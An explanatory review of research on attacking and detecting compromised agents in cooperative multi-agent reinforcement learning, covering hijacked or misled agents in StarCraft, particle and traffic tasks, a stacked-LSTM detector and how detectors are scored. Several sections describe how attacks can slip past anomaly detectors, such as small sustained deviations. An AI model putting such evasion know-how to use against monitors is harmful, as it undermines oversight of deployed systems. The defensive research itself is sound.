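# Detecting compromised agents in cooperative teams with ensembles of deep models

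## Cooperative teams, compromised agents and how a detector is scored

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. An agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings and chooses an action, such as steering a drone, setting a traffic light or moving a unit in a computer game. Because the agents in a team depend on one another, an attacker who controls one can disrupt the whole team's work. A compromised agent is a team member whose actions an attacker controls, either directly or by feeding it false observations.

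Researchers have built detectors that monitor team members' behavior and raise an alarm when one stops acting like a healthy agent. Most of these detectors are neural networks, and some combine several networks. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from simulated games and control tasks.

### Three agents and three landmarks

Three agents move around a flat world and must together cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. Nobody tells them who should go where. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) called this task cooperative navigation in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Researchers now download the Farama Foundation's version, *Simple Spread*.

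The state is the position of every agent and landmark, and the velocity of every agent, at one moment. An observation is the part of the state that one agent receives. In Simple Spread it is a list of 18 numbers, which give the agent's own velocity and position, the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents, and any messages from those agents. An action is what the agent does next, and the five options are to move left, right, up or down, or to do nothing. In each time step, all three agents act at once, the simulator computes the new state, and the team receives its reward. An episode is one run of the task from a new starting arrangement and lasts 25 time steps by default.

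The shared part of the reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = -\sum_{l=1}^{3} \min_i d_t(i,l),$$

where $d_t(i,l)$ is the distance from agent $i$ to landmark $l$. Only the closest agent to each landmark counts. If agents are sitting on two landmarks and the nearest agent to the third is 1.2 units away, the reward is −1.2, and all three agents receive that number whoever was at fault. (Simple Spread also deducts a point from an agent for each collision, so its default reward is not purely shared.)

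A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a mapping from the agent's own history of observations and actions, $h_i$, to an action or to a probability for each possible action, $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. Learning is the search for a set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected total reward over the episode. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a narrower definition, in which the policy depends only on the current observation. That is enough for simple tasks, but Amato notes that a policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than one with it when a single observation leaves out something important. Many teams therefore use recurrent neural networks, which carry information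 along a sequence. The best-known kind, long short-term memory (LSTM), is also common in detectors.

### Training together, acting alone

Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use information that no single agent will have later, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. Once deployed, each agent has only its own history. Researchers call this centralised training for decentralised execution, and Amato describes it as the most common arrangement in the field.

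Two algorithms of this kind recur in the attack and detection studies. MADDPG, from Lowe and colleagues, gives each agent a critic network and an actor network. The critic evaluates actions during training and has access to every agent's observations and actions. The actor uses only the agent's own observation, and it is the only network kept after training. In QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), each agent estimates the value of its own possible actions, and another network combines these estimates into a team value. The team value never falls when one agent's estimate rises, so each agent can take the action it rates highest.

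A second primer by Amato, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), says MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, although the centralised critic has become common. A detector works on behaviour and can be applied regardless of the algorithm that produced it, but results on MADDPG teams may come from weaker teams than engineers would train today.

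Engineers usually freeze the policies after training. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2022) explain that it is standard practice in safety-critical systems to validate a model and then stop its learning, so that no new problems develop. Freezing helps the defender because healthy behaviour stays fixed, so a detector can learn it. It also helps the attacker, who can treat the teammates as part of the environment and find a harmful policy for the captured agent by solving an ordinary single-agent learning problem. A frozen team also cannot learn to counter an attack in progress.

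### One hijacked agent

In the landmark task, where an agent should go depends on where the other two are heading. The agent learned this by training with teammates that pursued the same reward, and a hijacked teammate no longer behaves as they did.

Liu and colleagues took over one of three MADDPG agents and counted the landmarks that the team occupied per time step. The healthy team averaged 1.61. They then varied the attack rate, the share of time steps at which the attacker replaces the agent's action. At a rate of 100%, the average fell to between 0.49 and 0.69, depending on the attack method. As a rough guess, losing one of three agents should lower the average by a third, to about 1.07, so the two healthy agents seem to have done worse as well. One replay may show how this happened. The captured agent moved away just before a teammate reached a landmark, and the teammate then stood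 between two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode.

A falling reward suggests that something is wrong, but it is a poor guide to the source because all the agents receive the same reward. Teams can also fail when nobody has interfered with them. Gross and colleagues look for failures of this kind, in which the agents make incompatible choices. Giving each agent a separate reward would not reliably identify the source either. Murimi (2026) points out in *BARD-MARL* that in a network of traffic lights, a low reward at one junction may reflect congestion that began somewhere else.

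Teammates usually cannot see a suspect agent's observations, so if an attacker falsifies them, the team sees only the resulting action. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) base their threat model on this in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. To teammates, falsified observations and replaced actions both appear as odd actions, so one detector can cover both. A self-check by the victim would miss many of these attacks. Such checks look for manipulated observations, but Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) object in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker may also control the victim's actions.

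An agent that sees a teammate's position from one step to the next can infer how it moved, so it does not need a report of every action. The 2025 paper calls a teammate whose actions an agent can follow in this way an "observable neighbour". The paper's method requires every agent to be the observable neighbour of at least one other. In teams that have learned to communicate, Murimi's detector also uses the probabilities with which each agent's network opens a link to each of its neighbours.

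### Learning from normal behaviour or from labelled attacks

Anomaly detection is the search for data that don't fit an established pattern. In its strict form, the detector learns only from normal behaviour. Kazari and colleagues (2023) first trained the team, then let it play 20,000 attack-free episodes, during which a neural network learned to predict each teammate's next action from the observing agent's own observations. Once the team is deployed, a normality score measures how well the teammate's actual actions fit the predictions, and the detector raises an alarm if the score drops below a threshold.

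The alternative is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples of normal and attacked behaviour. Lischke, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained several standard classifiers on data that were about half normal and half attacked. They compared these with their own ensemble, which joins an LSTM classifier to LSTM networks that predict actions. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into a single judgement. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built with some randomness, and tends to be more accurate than a single tree.

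A model trained on normal behaviour can in principle flag a new kind of attack, but it will just as readily flag harmless behaviour that was missing from its training data. A classifier trained on known attacks can learn their signs closely, but the next attack may not show the same signs.

Murimi avoids labels in a different way, by comparing the agents with each other. An algorithm called Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and ranks agents as more suspicious the fewer splits it takes to separate them from the rest. This assumes that most of the team is healthy. In the experiments, the detector also received the true fraction of compromised agents, which a real operator would not know.

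### The test environments

All the environments below are simulations, and the team sizes are those of the studies named.

| Environment | Task | Team | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | Points on a plane cover landmarks, chase a prey (Tag) or hide from a rival which landmark is the target (physical deception) | 2 to 4 agents | Lischke and colleagues; Kazari and colleagues (2023); Kazari and colleagues (2025) |
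| StarCraft micromanagement | Each agent commands one unit in a battle against a computer-run army | 3, 5 or 10 agents | Lischke and colleagues; Kazari and colleagues (2023) |
| Level-based foraging | Agents cooperate to collect food on a grid | 5 agents | Kazari and colleagues (2023) |
| Multiwalker | Two-legged robots carry a load together | 5 agents | Kazari and colleagues (2025) |
| Pistonball | A row of pistons rises and falls to roll a ball along | 10 agents | Kazari and colleagues (2025) |
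| Traffic-signal grids | Each agent sets the lights at one junction | 25 or 100 agents | Murimi |

In StarCraft and foraging, an agent picks from a short list of actions. Multiwalker and Pistonball require continuous values, four per step for a walker and one for a piston, so a detector has to predict a spread of values. Episodes range from 25 steps in the particle tasks to 200 in Multiwalker, which affects how to read the scores.

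### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector watches 40 episodes of the landmark task, 1,000 time steps in all, and an attacker controls one agent throughout four of the episodes. The counts in this invented example are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked steps | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal steps | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 attacked steps and 45 of 900 normal ones. Its recall, or true positive rate, is the share of attacked steps it flags, which is 90%. Its false positive rate is the share of normal steps it flags, which is 5%. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, which is 90 of 135, or 67%. Of the three, only precision depends on how common attacks are. Lischke and colleagues attribute their ensemble's weak precision to training it on an even split of normal and attacked data and testing it on data that was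 not evenly split.

All three figures change with the threshold, because a more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also flags more healthy behaviour. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. An operator still has to pick a threshold, and the AUC alone doesn't show how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

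The studies also differ in what they count as a case. Lischke and colleagues score single time steps, as in the table. Kazari and colleagues score whole episodes in both of their papers. An attacked episode counts as detected if any teammate's detector raises an alarm at any step, and a healthy episode with even one alarm counts as a false positive.

Under the episode rule, recall in the invented example rises from 90% to 100%, because each of the four attacked episodes has 25 steps and only ten attacked steps were missed in total. The false positive rate could be as low as 6%, if all 45 false alarms fall within two of the 36 healthy episodes, or as high as 100%, if every healthy episode contains at least one. If false alarms occurred independently at 5% per step, about 72% of healthy episodes would contain at least one. Real false alarms probably cluster, particularly where the score averages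 over recent steps, but the rate per step is a poor guide to the rate per episode unless one knows how they cluster. Longer episodes widen the gap between per-step and per-episode rates, because each extra step is another chance for a true or false alarm.

Murimi scores a third unit, the agent, once over a whole run. On the grid of 25 junctions with a tenth of them compromised, the detector has to rank the two or three compromised agents above the others. It flags as many agents as the known compromised fraction implies. When that number equals the number of compromised agents, each one it misses means one junction wrongly flagged, so precision and recall are equal. Murimi leaves the choice of a threshold for real use to future work.

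## What an attacker can do through one compromised agent

How well a detector performs depends on the attack it faces. Security researchers describe an attack with a threat model, which states what the attacker controls, what they know and when they act.

An attacker who controls an agent's actions can replace them directly, for instance by intercepting the commands sent to a robot. An attacker who controls only the agent's observations has to alter them so that the agent's own policy picks a bad action. Agents in some teams also exchange messages, which *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) targets.

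An attacker can inspect the agents' neural networks in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. Black-box attackers still vary widely in how much access they have. Some record the team's observations and actions and train models to imitate its policies. Others practise in a copy of the environment with full information and lose that access only when the real attack begins.

Most of the attacks studied target frozen policies after training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, also tried interfering with training. They reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each episode, and the whole team learned to flee from the enemy. A detector trained on that team's behaviour would accept fleeing as normal, so anomaly detection depends on clean training.

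Attackers usually try to make the team's reward as low as possible, but they may have other goals. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) slightly altered some agents' observations in teams that learn under safety limits. The teams broke those limits more often while their reward stayed near normal, so an operator monitoring only the reward would not have noticed the attack.

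### A StarCraft unit misled through its observations

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) were the first to attack a cooperative team through one agent. The team was five StarCraft units trained with QMIX, two Stalkers and three Zealots, fighting an identical army run by the computer. The attacker could alter one Stalker's observations.

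The attack has two steps. First, the attacker uses reinforcement learning to find out which action by the Stalker would harm the team most in the long run. For this, the attacker only needs to be able to run the game with the trained agents. Second, the attacker searches for a small change to the Stalker's observation that makes its network choose that action. Lin and colleagues used the network's parameters for this search, so this step was white-box.

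The team's win rate fell from 98.9% (99.8% in the paper's results table) to 0%, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4. Each observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.3 on average, or less than 0.1 per number. But the method altered the numbers two at a time, so it probably made larger changes to only a few of them.

Misleading the Stalker did almost as much harm as controlling it, lowering the reward by 10.62 points compared with 10.65. The attacker didn't need much skill either. When Lin and colleagues controlled the Stalker directly and had it act at random, the team won only 3.4% of its battles.

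Larger teams withstand the loss of one member better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, ran the same kind of attack on other StarCraft maps, where a team of eight still won 32% of its battles and a team of 27 won 47%. Their own attack, which chooses a new victim at every step, cut those win rates to 0% and 28%. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again targets a single fixed victim, one Stalker in a five-unit QMIX team, and lowered the reward further than an earlier attack designed for cooperative teams.

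### Four strategies for a hijacked agent

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker direct control of one agent's actions and compared four strategies. The simplest strategy replaces the agent's action at random moments.

The timed attack waits for decisive moments. It measures how strongly the compromised agent $m$ favours one action over another:

$$c(s_t) = \max_{a} \pi^m(s_t, a) - \min_{a} \pi^m(s_t, a),$$

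where $\pi^m(s_t,a)$ is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action $a$ in state $s_t$. If all actions are about equally likely, $c$ is near 0 and the choice probably matters little. The attacker steps in only when $c$ exceeds a threshold $b$, and a lower threshold means a higher attack rate.

The "counterfactual" attack tries to disturb the teammates' choices as much as possible. Its objective is

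$$\max \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(p(a_t^{-m} \mid a_t^{m}, s_t)\ \Big\|\ p(a_t^{-m} \mid a_t^{*m}, s_t)\Big).$$

Here $a_t^{-m}$ stands for the teammates' actions, $a_t^{m}$ for the action the compromised agent would normally take and $a_t^{*m}$ for the attacker's replacement. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

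Suppose a teammate would normally go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If the replacement action leaves those odds unchanged, the divergence is 0. If it makes the teammate equally likely to go either way, the divergence is 0.37, and if it reverses the odds, the divergence is 1.76. All agents act at once, so a teammate can react only from the next step on. The attacker therefore plans several steps ahead. The objective doesn't include the reward because the attack is designed on the assumption that teammates pushed into unfamiliar situations will do badly.

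In the "zero-sum" attack, the attacker trains a policy for the compromised agent that minimises the team's total reward, much as in the first step of Lin and colleagues' attack.

The table gives the results when the attacker replaced 25% of the agent's actions. Each cell shows the white-box result, then the black-box result. In physical deception, the figure is the team's distance from the landmark it has to reach, so higher is worse for the team.

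| Strategy | Landmarks occupied (navigation) | Distance to target (deception) | Win rate (StarCraft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.611 | 0.163 | 0.955 |
| Random timing | 1.311 / 1.325 | 0.225 / 0.200 | 0.32 / 0.475 |
| Decisive moments | 1.308 / 1.333 | 0.418 / 0.343 | 0.18 / 0.135 |
| Disturbing teammates | 1.007 / 1.150 | 0.196 / 0.182 | 0.190 / 0.135 |
| Minimising team reward | 1.102 / 1.09 | 0.188 / 0.175 | 0.210 / 0.528 |

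In StarCraft, the white-box attack at decisive moments cut the win rate from 0.955 to 0.18, a fall of 77.5 percentage points. The paper's text describes this as a reduction of at least 18%, but 0.18 is the win rate that remained. At an attack rate of 50%, the team's win rate was at most 0.15 under every strategy.

No strategy was best in every task. In navigation, timing the attacks made no difference at this attack rate, while disturbing the teammates lowered the average to 1.007 landmarks. That is slightly below the roughly 1.07 expected if the team had lost the agent altogether, even though the agent still chose three quarters of its own actions. In physical deception, attacks aimed at the team did little damage and the timed attack did the most. Liu and colleagues suggest that disturbing teammates works best in purely cooperative tasks, whereas physical deception also involves an opponent.

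Denying the attacker access to the agents' networks did little to protect the team. In this black-box setting, the attacker watched the agents and trained networks to imitate them. Errors in the imitations weakened the disturbance attack in navigation, but two of the four attacks on the StarCraft team did more harm than their white-box versions. The table has no margins of error, so small differences may be noise.

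Attacking more steps usually did more damage in these tests, but that is not a general rule. In a navigation task in *Finding the Weakest Link*, two of the attacks on messages worked at moderate attack rates but lost their effect at higher ones.

### Steering teammates, striking helpers and working with little access

Changing a teammate's action does not always hurt the team, since the new action may be as good as the old one. The attack in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) therefore steers teammates towards particular bad actions. One network learns to predict how each teammate will respond to the compromised agent. A separate learning agent, used only during training, proposes the action for each teammate that would hurt the team most in the long run. The attacker earns extra reward when the predicted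 responses are close to those proposals.

Li and colleagues first considered rewarding the attacker for mutual information, which measures how much its action reveals about a teammate's next one. An attacker can increase this measure by adapting to what its teammates were going to do anyway, so Li and colleagues kept only the part that reflects influence on the teammates. This made the attack stronger.

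The attacker never sees the teammates' networks or alters their observations, but it needs the full state and the reward while it trains in a simulator. The attack did more damage than the rival attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Li and colleagues also tested it on ten small physical robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the rival attacks, the hijacked robot drove off and the others gathered as usual, but under the new attack, one uncompromised robot joined the hijacked one instead of the group.

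The Wolfpack attack starts with one compromised agent and then also targets the teammates that respond to it (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The attacker replaces one agent's action for a single step, estimates which teammates will change their behaviour most in response, for example by moving in to protect it, and attacks those teammates for the next three steps. On most maps, this happened only once or twice per battle. Averaged over six StarCraft maps, the attack lowered the win rate of QMIX teams from 98.7% to 39.4%, while an attack that hits one agent at a time lowered it to 69.6%. The damage varied widely, with a team of eight marines winning 11.4% of its battles and a team of three Stalkers facing three Zealots still winning 84.4%.

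This attacker needs a lot of access, including control over several agents' actions and the team's learned value estimates. Teams can also be trained against the attack, and one that Lee and colleagues trained this way still won 93.4% of its battles.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two attackers with very little access. The first can read and alter the agents' observations but cannot see actions, rewards or policies. It learns to predict each agent's observation from the others', then alters the observations so that they no longer agree. Two agents chasing the same target might then see it in different places. Observations from 1,000 steps could be enough to prepare this attack. The second attacker cannot read the observations, and adds a fixed pattern that pushes each agent's observation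 in a different direction. Across 22 tasks, both attackers often did serious damage, though on several StarCraft maps the second did hardly more than random noise.

In most of these tests, the attacker altered every agent's observations. The attack that reads observations stayed strong as long as it affected at least half of the team, so the results are weaker evidence of what a single compromised agent can do. Andam and colleagues also note that an attack can succeed without making the team fail. In a foraging task, episodes became up to 285% longer at the largest alteration they allowed.

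### The traces that attacks leave in behaviour

Few of these studies ran a detector, so one mostly has to infer how visible an attack is from the way it works.

The most obvious sign of an attack is an improbable action. The timed attack should produce the clearest signs, because it replaces the agent's action only when the agent strongly favours one. If the threshold $b$ is 0.8, the favoured action has a probability above 0.8, so any replacement has a probability below 0.2. A teammate observes from a different position and cannot predict the agent as precisely, but many of these replacements should still stand out. At a low attack rate, the normal steps between attacks will dilute a score averaged over time. Randomly timed attacks also replace actions when the agent has no strong preference, and those replacements leave little trace.

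Another trace is a drop in the variety of the agent's actions. The misled Stalker left its team at the start of the battle, hid until the others were nearly defeated and then walked towards the enemy to be killed. Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues saw hijacked units behave in much the same way. Healthy units sometimes retreat too, so a single step backwards doesn't prove an attack, but a long run of the same few actions is suspicious. A detector could find this drop in variety by comparing how often the agent uses each action with how often it normally does. Random replacement instead makes behaviour more varied than usual.

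Coordinated attacks are harder to recognise by examining one agent at a time. In a Wolfpack attack, each agent misbehaves for only a few steps, and the best clue may be that several do so in quick succession. A detector that scores each agent separately and averages over a long window could miss the attack.

Much of the evidence of an adversarial minority influence attack appears in the behavior of the healthy agents. In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, Li and colleagues found that the healthy agents reached the enemy at different times and scattered their fire instead of concentrating it on one target. A detector might therefore detect a problem but flag a healthy agent as the compromised one.

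Small deviations that continue over many steps should be the hardest to see. Where actions are continuous, as in robot control, an attacker can make each movement slightly too strong or too weak while staying within the range healthy agents use. No single step looks odd, so a detector has to add up the deviations over time. Altered observations can have a similar effect when an agent chooses from a short list of actions, because they may lead it to its second-best action rather than an absurd one. When Guo and colleagues altered observations slightly, the units seemed to fight almost normally but no longer worked together, and a five-unit QMIX team's win rate fell from 97% to 9%. Chen and colleagues did run a detector, the one Kazari and colleagues published in 2023. In all eight of their tasks, it performed worse when the attacker misled one agent or a few selected ones through their observations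 than when the attacker controlled an agent directly. Random changes to every agent's observations were the easiest attack to detect.

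## The stacked-LSTM ensemble

The six researchers who compared four strategies for a hijacked agent also built a detector for this kind of attack. The two papers, both from 2022, are cited as Lischke and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. The detector combines the two approaches to detection. One neural network learns from labelled examples to tell attacked time steps from normal ones. Other networks, one per agent, each learn to predict their agent's actions, and an action counts as an anomaly if its predicted probability is too low.

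All of these networks are LSTMs. Learned components called gates control what enters an LSTM's memory, what stays there and what the network outputs. A stacked LSTM has several LSTM layers, with each layer's output used as the next layer's input.

Both halves of the detector have precedents in work on other kinds of data. In 2015, Malhotra and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict normal time series and looked for unusually large prediction errors. In 2018, Naseer and colleagues used a binary LSTM to label computer network traffic as normal or anomalous.

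### A classifier, then one predictor per agent

The detector handles each time step as follows:

1. It collects the observations and actions of all agents for the current step and a few steps before it.
2. A binary LSTM, the classifier, labels the step as normal or anomalous. If the label is "anomalous", a human investigates.
3. If the label is "normal", the step goes on to the predictive LSTMs. Each predictor gives a probability for every action its agent could have taken.
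4. The detector looks up the probability of the action each agent actually took. The step passes only if every one of those actions had at least a minimum probability. Otherwise the detector flags it.

Lischke and colleagues ran a binary LSTM on its own for comparison, giving it the current step and the three before it. They presumably gave the classifier inside the ensemble the same history.

They write the predictor for agent $m$ as

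$$\vec a^{\,m}_{t,t+h} = \omega^m\big([a^m_{t-h},\dots,a^m_t],\ [a^{-m}_{t-h},\dots,a^{-m}_t],\ [s_{t-h},\dots,s_t]\big).$$

Here $\omega^m$ is the LSTM, $a^m$ is the agent's actions, $a^{-m}$ is its teammates' actions, and $s$ is the states. Each state is all the agents' observations joined together. The number $h$ sets the length in steps of both the input history and the prediction, so the output is the predicted actions from step $t$ to step $t+h$. The paper uses $m$ for the compromised agent, but a defender does not know in advance which agent that will be and so needs a predictor for each.

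The minimum probability is 0.10 in the two particle tasks, where an agent has five possible actions, and 0.05 in StarCraft, where it has nine. Lischke and colleagues justify these values by the number of actions. Choosing uniformly at random would give each action a probability of 0.20 in the particle tasks and about 0.11 in StarCraft, so both minimums are roughly half of chance.

### A worked example

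Suppose that, in the landmark task, a predictor gives one agent's next action these probabilities:

| Action | Predicted probability | Result if the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.62 | Passes |
| Up | 0.21 | Passes |
| Nothing | 0.09 | Flagged |
| Right | 0.05 | Flagged |
| Down | 0.03 | Flagged |

The agent does nothing. The predictor gave that a probability of 0.09, which is below 0.10, so the detector flags the whole step.

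A healthy agent will sometimes do nothing here as well. Suppose the predictions are calibrated, so that actions given a 9% probability occur 9% of the time. The agent then takes one of the three forbidden actions 9 + 5 + 3 = 17% of the time, and the detector flags it each time. If all three agents have predictions like these and act independently, the chance that the detector flags at least one of them is $1 - 0.83^3$, or 43%. Real agents respond to the same situation, so their flags would probably coincide to some extent. The chance would range from 17% if the flags always coincided to 51% if they never did.

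These numbers show how the rule behaves and are not an estimate of the detector's real error rate. A trained QMIX agent normally takes the action it rates highest, so a predictor with enough information could predict the next action with near certainty and would rarely flag a healthy agent. A predictor that has learned less spreads its probability more widely across the actions, so more of them can fall just below the threshold.

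Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would leave only "down" forbidden. The detector would then flag a healthy agent 3% of the time, and at least one of three healthy agents about 9% of the time. But an attacker could also make the agent stand still or go right without raising an alarm.

A fixed threshold flags nothing when the predictor rates all five actions equally likely, because a probability of 0.20 passes. The rule also checks each step separately. An agent that goes up ten times in a row, with the same predictions each time, passes at every step, although a healthy agent would do this only about once in six million tries. The classifier might catch such a run because it receives several steps at once, but the threshold on the predictors can't. The 2023 detector by Kazari and colleagues takes earlier steps into account by averaging its score over a window. However, its score compares the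 probability of the observed action with that of the most likely one, so when all five are equally likely, every action still gets the best possible score.

### Conflicting definitions of the error and the threshold

Lischke and colleagues also describe the comparison in terms of an error vector,

$$\vec e_{t,t+h} = \vec a^{\,m}_{t,t+h,\,\text{obs}} - \vec a^{\,m}_{t,t+h,\,\text{pred}},$$

which is the observed actions minus the predicted ones. They write that it is based on the Mahalanobis distance, but the formula is plain subtraction. The squared Mahalanobis distance between an observation $x$ and a predicted mean $\mu$ is

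$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely the values normally spread and how they vary together. With a single number, this amounts to dividing the error by the usual spread. An error of 0.2 gives a distance of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.4. The error vector has no such correction. Kazari and colleagues included it in their 2025 detector for continuous actions, in which the network predicts both the mean and the covariance.

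In the tasks that Lischke and colleagues used, an action is a choice from a short list, so it isn't obvious what subtracting one from another means. One natural solution is to write the observed action as a 1 in a row of zeros. In the worked example, where the agent does nothing, the error is then

$$(0,\,0,\,1,\,0,\,0) - (0.62,\,0.21,\,0.09,\,0.05,\,0.03) = (-0.62,\,-0.21,\,0.91,\,-0.05,\,-0.03).$$

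The entry for the action taken is 1 minus its predicted probability. In the paper's algorithm, the detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.10, it would flag any action with a predicted probability below 0.90, including the agent's most likely action at 0.62. To match the probability rule, the threshold on the error would have to be 0.90. The two rules therefore need different values of $\alpha$, although Lischke and colleagues use the same symbol for both.

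They also give three accounts of where the threshold comes from. In one passage it is a "predefined threshold" called $\sigma$. In the algorithm it is $\alpha$, and the detector learns it by maximising the F1 score on the training data. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only when both are high. The third account is the reasoning from the number of actions that leads to 0.10 and 0.05. The difference matters in practice. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so a threshold tuned on data in which half the steps are attacked will usually be too quick to flag when attacks are rarer. A threshold set from the number of actions has no such dependence, but it also has no connection to how good the predictors are.

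Other details conflict too. The printed algorithm omits the classifier. The formula for the predictor includes the agent's action at step $t$ among the inputs, although that is the first action it has to predict, so a network could learn simply to copy it. The accompanying text ends the list of past actions at step $t-1$, which makes more sense. The formal condition for passing a step requires every observed action to appear among the sufficiently probable predictions, but the prediction need not be for the same agent. Read literally, this condition would let an agent go left without an alarm because the detector expected a teammate to go left. Lischke and colleagues probably intended a separate check for each agent, since they describe separate predictors.

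These may all be slips in a six-page paper, but anyone rebuilding the detector would have to guess which version produced the published results, and the number of false alarms would depend on that guess.

### Training data, attacks and baselines

The data come from three tasks: cooperative navigation with three agents, physical deception with two agents and a rival, and a StarCraft battle of three marines against three. MADDPG trained the teams in the first two tasks and QMIX trained the marines. Lischke and colleagues recorded the teams operating normally, then recorded them again while an adversarial policy controlled one agent. About half of the training data came from normal runs and half from runs under attack.

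It isn't clear whether the predictors were trained only on the normal half. If they were also trained on the attacked half, they would have learned to give some of the attacker's actions enough probability to pass as normal. Kazari and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by training their predictors on attack-free episodes.

The attacks in the detection data almost certainly come from Liu and colleagues, although the detection paper attributes them to Lin and colleagues. In the data, the attacker directly controls one of three marines, with white-box and black-box versions and attack rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. All of this matches the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who call their approach "fundamentally different" from that of Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues altered what one Stalker in a team of five observed. The detection paper does not specify which of the four strategies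 by Liu and colleagues it used.

The mix-up matters because the ensemble could do worse against falsified observations. Its predictors use every agent's observations, including the compromised agent's. If an attacker falsifies that agent's observation and the detector receives the same false version, the agent will respond to it as it normally would, and the predictor may assign the action a high probability. The teammates' observations might still reveal the contradiction, but Lischke and colleagues did not test this. Detectors like those of Kazari and colleagues avoid the problem because each agent predicts its teammates' actions from its own observations.

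Using every agent's observations also has a practical drawback. The team's policies need no central link after training, but this detector needs one at every step to collect what each agent observes and does.

Lischke and colleagues compared the ensemble with five baselines:

- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates normal from attacked steps by the widest margin
- a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which gives a step the most common label among the most similar training steps
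- a random forest
- a neural network with four dense layers and no memory
- a binary LSTM with three layers

Every baseline except the binary LSTM received only the current step, so the others could not have recognised an attack that shows only over several steps, such as a unit gradually leaving its team. Giving them the last four steps in one list would have made the comparison fairer.

### Precision and recall

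The full results for the ensemble are:

| Task | Attack rate | Recall, white-box | Recall, black-box | Precision, white-box | Precision, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 25% | 83% | 91% | 37% | 37% |
| | 50% | 92.5% | 95% | 88% | 64% |
| | 75% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 81% |
| | 100% | 96% | 97% | 91% | 100% |
| Physical deception | 25% | 85% | 95% | 28% | 32% |
| | 50% | 92% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
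| | 75% | 93% | 98% | 87% | 81% |
| | 100% | 92% | 96% | 84% | 100% |
| StarCraft | 25% | 91% | 90% | 39% | 71% |
| | 50% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 61% |
| | 75% | 99% | 85% | 92% | 82% |
| | 100% | 98.5% | 90% | 90% | 77% |

The ensemble caught most attacked steps in every setting, with recall between 83% and 99% in the paper's table. Lischke and colleagues also write that some attacks went undetected only 0.1% of the time, which would be a recall of 99.9%, and that detection reached "up to 100%" at high attack rates. No recall in the table is that high, and the only figures of 100% are for precision. If the table's entries are averages, recall may have been higher for one of the four attack strategies, but the researchers don't identify one.

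At an attack rate of 25%, the detector found at least 90% of attacks in four of the six settings, though their suggestion that it can do so isn't limited to those four. In the white-box versions of navigation and physical deception, recall was 83% and 85%, respectively.

Missing one attacked step in six is not a serious weakness. A navigation episode usually lasts 25 steps, so at an attack rate of 25% the attacker replaces about six actions. A detector with 83% recall would catch about five, which is plenty to show that something is wrong. When an attack lasts many steps, false alarms are therefore a more important problem than the occasional miss. Lischke and colleagues judge a detector mainly by recall because they argue that it should above all leave as few attacks undetected as possible, but a detector could reach 100% recall by flagging every step.

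### False alarms at low attack rates

At an attack rate of 25%, white-box precision was between 28% and 39%, so the detector raised between 1.6 and 2.6 false alarms for every correct one.

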